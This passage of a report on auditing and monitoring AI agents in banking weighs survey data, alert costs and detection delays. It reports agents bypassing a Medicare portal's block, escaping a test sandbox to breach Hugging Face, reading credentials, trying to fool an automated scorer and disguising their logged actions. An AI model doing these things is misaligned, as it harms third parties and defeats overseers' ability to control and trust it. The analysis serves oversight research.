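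Surveys give some idea of how many firms have these problems, although companies that sell a remedy paid for most of the surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in autumn 2025 for Strata Identity, which sells identity software. Only 28% said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments, and 84% doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access. In the survey for Aembit, 68% said they couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

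Surveys of financial firms give milder results. In a survey for TrendAI, a security company, 31% of 407 respondents in finance, insurance and accounting said they lacked observability or auditability over their agents (IFA Magazine, *Financial services risk being overwhelmed by agentic AI wave*). Grant Thornton (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, found that 20% of its banking respondents weren't confident of passing an independent audit of their AI governance and controls. The gap between 20% and 84% may partly reflect differences in the questions, since a bank can have good general AI policies but poor records of what its agents do. Cybersecurity Dive reports on another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 340 people, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 21% of respondents didn't know whether they'd had a security incident involving AI tools.

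Arctera's *State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 500 people who work on compliance, legal, risk or IT matters in finance, healthcare and energy. Of these, 72% were confident of detecting AI-related risks, but only 18% said they began investigations with most of the data ready. Over half spent at least a quarter of their investigation time gathering and reconciling data. Mitchell's *AI governance gap leaves firms unable to prove decisions* (2026) reports from the same research that 71% of organisations using AI felt very or extremely prepared to produce an audit trail, but only 19% had the necessary controls. Arctera, which sells compliance software, chose which controls counted as necessary. The survey also concerns communications written with AI's help, so its findings may not apply to agents that change accounts.

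These surveys measure what respondents believe about their firms, and none required anyone to reconstruct a case. Arctera's results suggest that many of those beliefs are too optimistic.

### A shared test for banks

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a complete audit of a deployed system, which would require a deployment where the researchers already know the violations. It would also require agreement on what to record, but a survey cited in *K-Dense BYOK* found no shared scheme for what an agent's record should contain.

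A supervisor or an industry group could write 100 credit-limit requests and have several banks run them through their own agents in test copies of their systems. Staff would plant the problems described above, such as an outdated policy, an agent using an analyst's login, a retry after a refusal and a change that bypasses the gate. The organisers would record what actually happened in each case. Investigators from another bank would then use the case number and the logs to establish what changed, on what basis and with whose authority. They could answer that there isn't enough evidence in the records to tell, and that answer should score higher than a confident mistake.

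Each bank should run the test twice with different investigators, once with only the agent's own logs and once with the independent records as well. If the investigators did almost as well without the independent records, there would be much less reason to require those records before granting any write access. If they did far worse, banks would have better evidence for that requirement than the arguments and coding experiments available now.

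The test would also show which obstacles matter most. A bank could learn, for instance, that adding case identifiers to its tools fixed most of its failures, while recording every message between agents fixed few. Researchers could also run the first independent test of Algorithm 5 by applying it to the same cases and counting how often it returned "complete" when the true account showed a violation.

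If investigators got 90 of the 100 cases right, the true rate could be between about 83% and 94%, so the test could separate good record-keeping from bad but couldn't rank banks with similar scores. The cases would contain no real customers, which removes the privacy objection to sharing them. Banks could also take part before giving any agent write access to a live account.

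## Whether monitoring catches harmful actions in time

A bank can keep perfect records of its agent's actions and still lose money because of them if nobody checks the records until a customer complains. The case for monitoring agents before giving them write access assumes that a person or a program will notice a harmful action and stop it in time to prevent or reduce harm. In the best-documented incident of 2026, software raised an alarm two weeks before the worst of the damage, but staff let the agents continue.

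### What logging, detection and review cost

Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. The bank could log every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents, but they think keeping and processing it all would be impractically expensive. Other companies would hold some of the data and might not share it.

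Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle at a small bank. If its agents take 10,000 actions a day and each leaves 400 kilobytes of text, roughly as much as a novel, the bank would store 4 gigabytes a day. Over the 25 months for which Regulation B requires banks to keep credit records, that adds up to about 3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A bank with a thousand times the volume would need 3 petabytes, which is expensive. Most banks will probably spend more on protecting the personal data, getting records from vendors and having somebody read them.

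Srikumar and Nguyen expect AI to do most of the real-time detection. As evidence on cost, they cite Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations. They report that the classifiers at first added over 20% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a full check only on what the light check flagged. For example, if the light check adds 0.5% and the full check adds 23%, sending 2% of traffic to the full check brings the total added cost to 0.5% + (2% × 23%), or about 1%.

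The saving lets more harmful actions through, because any that pass the light check never reach the full one. If each check catches 95% of the harmful actions that reach it, the two together catch about 90%. Anthropic's figures show that a two-step detector can be cheap to run, but they don't show that it would work at a bank, because Anthropic's classifiers look for forbidden content rather than wrong credit limits.

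The work of reviewing alerts is harder to reduce. When software flags a new client's case, a person has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of lending as well as practice at sorting alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. That figure covers cybersecurity staff and doesn't measure how many real alerts tired analysts miss, which a bank needs to know.

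They recommend monitoring each agent according to its risk, so that one checking loan applications gets far more attention than one summarising meetings. They also recommend logging selectively, and point out that network security teams learned to sample traffic, for instance by logging 1 packet of data in 1,000. Sampling works for attacks that involve thousands of packets, but a single misdirected wire transfer has only a 0.1% chance of turning up in such a sample. A bank would do better to record every write and save money by analysing only part of the record.

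### How many alerts are real

Suppose one of the bank's 10,000 daily actions is harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless ones, the rate that Nian and colleagues measured for their gate on a small test set. The bank can expect these results each day:

- False alerts: 9,999 × 0.012 ≈ 120
- True alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

About 1 alert in 134 is real, even though the detector scores well on its own accuracy measures. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. To get equal numbers of each, the bank would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1.2% to about 0.009%.

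If each alert takes ten minutes, reviewing them takes about 20 hours a day, or roughly three analysts. At a hypothetical $60 an hour, that costs $1,200. If running the agents' model costs $1,000 a day, even a 20% overhead for detection adds only $200, so most of the monitoring cost is human review. If the workload leads analysts to dismiss half of the real alerts unread, the firm acts on only 45% of harmful actions, even with a detector that catches 90% of them.

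The bank can improve these figures by limiting live alerts to writes that it can't undo. Suppose there are 200 of these a day. The result depends on how many of the harmful actions are among them:

| Actions that can trigger an alert | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | False alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 120 | 0.9 | 133 |
| 200 irreversible writes, including half of the harmful actions | 2.4 | 0.45 | 5 |
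| 200 irreversible writes, including 1 in 20 of the harmful actions | 2.4 | 0.045 | 53 |

In the second row, an analyst spends less than half an hour a day on alerts and can read each one properly. The gate could also hold every flagged payment until the analyst decides, which would delay two or three payments a day.

But the detector no longer covers half of the harmful actions, so the bank has to find those another way, such as by checking the day's changes overnight. Extending live alerts to the other 9,800 actions would catch 0.45 more harmful actions a day, but would add about 118 alerts and cost roughly $1,180 in analysts' time. That is worth it only if catching such an action at once, instead of overnight, saves more than about $2,600, which it plainly doesn't for a mistaken $500 limit increase.

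### How long detection took in three cases

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the site had refused the agent some information and the agent found a way round the block. Ministers described the impact as minor.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to set out a timeline of the delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and was not read for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the access.

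Faster detection would have removed at most 54 of those days. The rest were taken up by notifying the agency and by the agency's response. A monitor could have stopped the access only by acting during the agent's session that morning.

*Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, March 2026) reported that faulty guidance from one of Meta's agents led an engineer to expose company and user data to employees who shouldn't have seen it. The incident lasted about two hours, so Meta noticed it within that time. Meta said the data didn't leave the company.

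Accounts differ on what the agent did. Srikumar and Nguyen write that it exposed the data. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), it gave bad advice and acted without approval. If Knowles is right that the engineer made the change, a monitor that watched only the agent's writes would have had nothing to flag. A monitor on the data system's permissions could have caught the change regardless of who made it.

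**The Hugging Face breach.** In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off, when the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signs:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
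- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to the test and found agents using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other machines. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after that service had crashed, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July.

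Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

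According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own AI-assisted detection linked several suspicious signals and flagged an intrusion by agents that had already spent a weekend moving through its systems. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

| Case | Harm began | Monitoring or review found it | Delay |
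|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, in a retrospective review | Up to 54 days |
| Meta | March | During the incident | At most about 2 hours |
| Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | 11 July | 19 July, after earlier alerts on 27 June and 5 July | 8 days, or none if staff had acted on the earlier alerts |

These cases can't show how long detection usually takes, because an error that a monitor catches within a minute rarely makes the news. OpenAI's agents were also running without the safeguards that its customers get, and some were there to practise hacking, so a bank's credit-limit agent should be much easier to contain.

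### Alerts that nobody acts on

The alert on 27 June came 14 days before the breach. The detector worked, but people misjudged what it had found, so a better detector wouldn't have helped that day. Monitoring prevents harm only if every step after the alert works too. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful actions, staff read 90% of its alerts in time, they judge 80% of those correctly, and the off switch works 95% of the time. The bank then stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 62%, of the harmful actions. Raising detection to 99% would raise that to only about 68%, while getting every judgement right would raise it to about 77%.

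OpenAI has since tried to make the process depend less on judgement. It is extending software that checks its models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. The software should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

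OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, which would have left plenty of time to act. But OpenAI put the detector in place after learning what had happened, and a known incident can't show how many false pages the detector would send in an ordinary week. The alert of 27 June also reached staff in time.

A bank could copy the rule of pausing when uncertain. At the invented bank, an hour would often be soon enough to reverse a mistaken limit increase before the customer spent the money. An hour would be too slow for an instant payment, which can be final within seconds, or for a failure like Knight Capital's, which took 45 minutes.

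An agent can keep acting for hours after a correct alert. On 19 July, OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The bank should therefore cut the agent's write access automatically at the first serious alert and have people decide afterwards whether to restore it. This is practical only if false alerts are rare, which is another reason to limit live alerts to a small set of actions.

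### What the records showed afterwards

Hugging Face recovered over 17,000 events from the breach and used AI to work out a timeline in hours, which it says usually takes days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines. A bank that plans to use AI in its investigations should test it beforehand on logs that contain real attack commands.

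Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. Investigators matched logs the agent left on an outside machine with records from Hugging Face's platform, much as an auditor would compare an agent trace with a card system's change log.

These records still didn't show whose agents they were. When Hugging Face announced the breach, it didn't know which model was behind it. The two companies connected their findings only after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its own agents' files and contacted the company. By then, each company had evidence the other needed. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and both investigations had found the same account at an outside service.

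Outside investigators could establish more about the agents' motives because they had transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which a log of actions would lack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

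The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agent had disguised what it ran in some entries, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs. Either way, agents outside a laboratory experiment have tried to falsify the record of their own work, and some partly succeeded.

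In the Medicare case, OpenAI was able to report months later that its model had read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. According to Information Age, the Australian agency then checked its own logs for anything the model had done that OpenAI had not reported. A bank would need its own logs to check a vendor's incident report in the same way.

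### Monitors that share the agent's faults

Many firms use one AI to watch another. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that a checker can share the agent's blind spots if it uses the same model, sees the same evidence and pursues the same objective. The paper examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, but only 4 clearly described an independent checker and only 2 a way to recover from a bad action. These counts cover only what developers have published, and firms may have controls they don't describe. One person also did most of the document coding.

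A second monitor can lose most of its benefit if it tends to miss the same harmful actions as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second misses 60% of the actions the first misses, 6% get past both. The second monitor then catches 4 more harmful actions in every 100 instead of 9, and still adds its own false alarms.

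*When Agents Act Unwatched* doesn't measure how often this happens, and the best available figures, which come from the July breach, support different conclusions. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack quickly joined in. The agents ran on a small number of OpenAI models and recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. So copies of a model can repeat the same bad decision even when they can tell that it's wrong. But these agents were exchanging messages and had similar goals, so the figure is weak evidence of how a monitor working alone would behave.

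A separate reviewer did better in OpenAI's experiments. The company offers a feature in which another model reviews an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. When OpenAI applied it to a set of runs from the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The result is preliminary and comes from a company testing its own product, but it suggests that a related model can spot a bad action if its only job is to judge it, whereas a model working to finish the task may go ahead anyway.

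A bank can reduce shared errors by giving the monitor different evidence as well as a different model. A monitor that reads only the agent's summary of a payslip won't notice a wrong income, but a simple check against the customer's salary payments could. The bank can also measure the overlap by planting harmful actions and counting how many both monitors miss.

A vendor that monitors its own agents may be slow to report incidents. OpenAI had the only detailed records of what its agent did before reaching the Medicare portal, and it took 29 days after documenting the incident to tell the agency. A bank that relies on its vendor's monitoring could face the same delay, so its contract should require the vendor to report an incident within a set time of first documenting it.

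Outside review helps, but the vendor usually controls reviewers' access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. OpenAI could redact information that wasn't public, and its investigation process and planned fixes were outside the review's scope. The reviewers could therefore tell the public a good deal about the agents but little about why staff had let the tests continue. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which METR accepts could take weeks or months.

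A business unit that reviews its own agent has an incentive to dismiss alerts. The card business at the invented bank saves money while the agent works and has to find extra staff when it stops. If its own managers decide which alerts are serious, they may honestly conclude that most aren't. The bank could have its risk function review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the original decisions. It should also let the risk function switch the agent off without asking the card business.

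### What late detection can still do

Defenders of monitoring reply that detection that comes too late for one customer can still protect later ones. For example, an overnight check might find that an agent has misread a lending policy, an error that would otherwise have continued until a monthly review. When an error happens only once, such as a single payment to the wrong account, finding it sooner prevents no further losses, though it may improve the chance of recovering the money.

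The 2026 cases support this reply. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and blocked the test. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. At a bank, late detection could likewise lead to an agent's demotion.

Investigating one incident can also reveal others. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access during a wider review it began after the Hugging Face breach, according to Information Age. It could search old runs for similar conduct only because it had kept records of them. The Australian government then closed the weakness in its portal, which someone with worse intentions might otherwise have found.

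The agents copied private code from Hugging Face, and replacing passwords afterwards doesn't undo that. The case for late detection is therefore strongest for errors that repeat and can be corrected, and weakest for a single large wire transfer.

### Data that would show how much monitoring is enough

For each kind of write, banks would need to record when the action happened, when an alert appeared, when a person read it, when somebody stopped the agent and when the harm could no longer be undone. A bank could use these five times to work out how many harmful actions it caught early enough and which step delayed the rest. It should also log every false alert and how long staff spent on it.

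Harmful actions that a monitor missed are hard to count because it didn't flag them. If one case in 10,000 involves a harmful action and each review takes ten minutes, analysts reviewing random cases would work for nearly 1,700 hours for each one they found. Comparing the results of two separate searches takes less work. Suppose the monitor finds 60 harmful actions over several months, audits and customer complaints find 50, and 40 are on both lists. The monitor caught 40 of the 50 found by audits and complaints, so its detection rate is about 80%, and the true total is about 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75. The two lists together contain 70, which leaves about 5 that nobody found.

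This estimate is too optimistic if the monitor and the auditors tend to miss the same actions, for example because the auditors start from the monitor's alerts. The bank can check the estimate against the monitor's results on planted errors.

A bank could also run a trial on writes that it can undo. It would randomly assign half of its accounts to live alerts and half to an overnight check, then compare losses, affected customers and staff time. If one harmful action of this kind occurred every two days, a 200-day trial would produce about 50 in each group, enough to show a large difference but not a small one. Wire transfers are too risky for such a trial, and harmful ones are probably too rare at any single bank to study there, so supervisors would have to pool banks' records.

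With these figures, a bank could stop adding monitoring once another hour of review would cost more than the harm it prevented. It could also identify the writes for which no amount of monitoring is enough, because the money is gone before the fastest alert reaches anyone.
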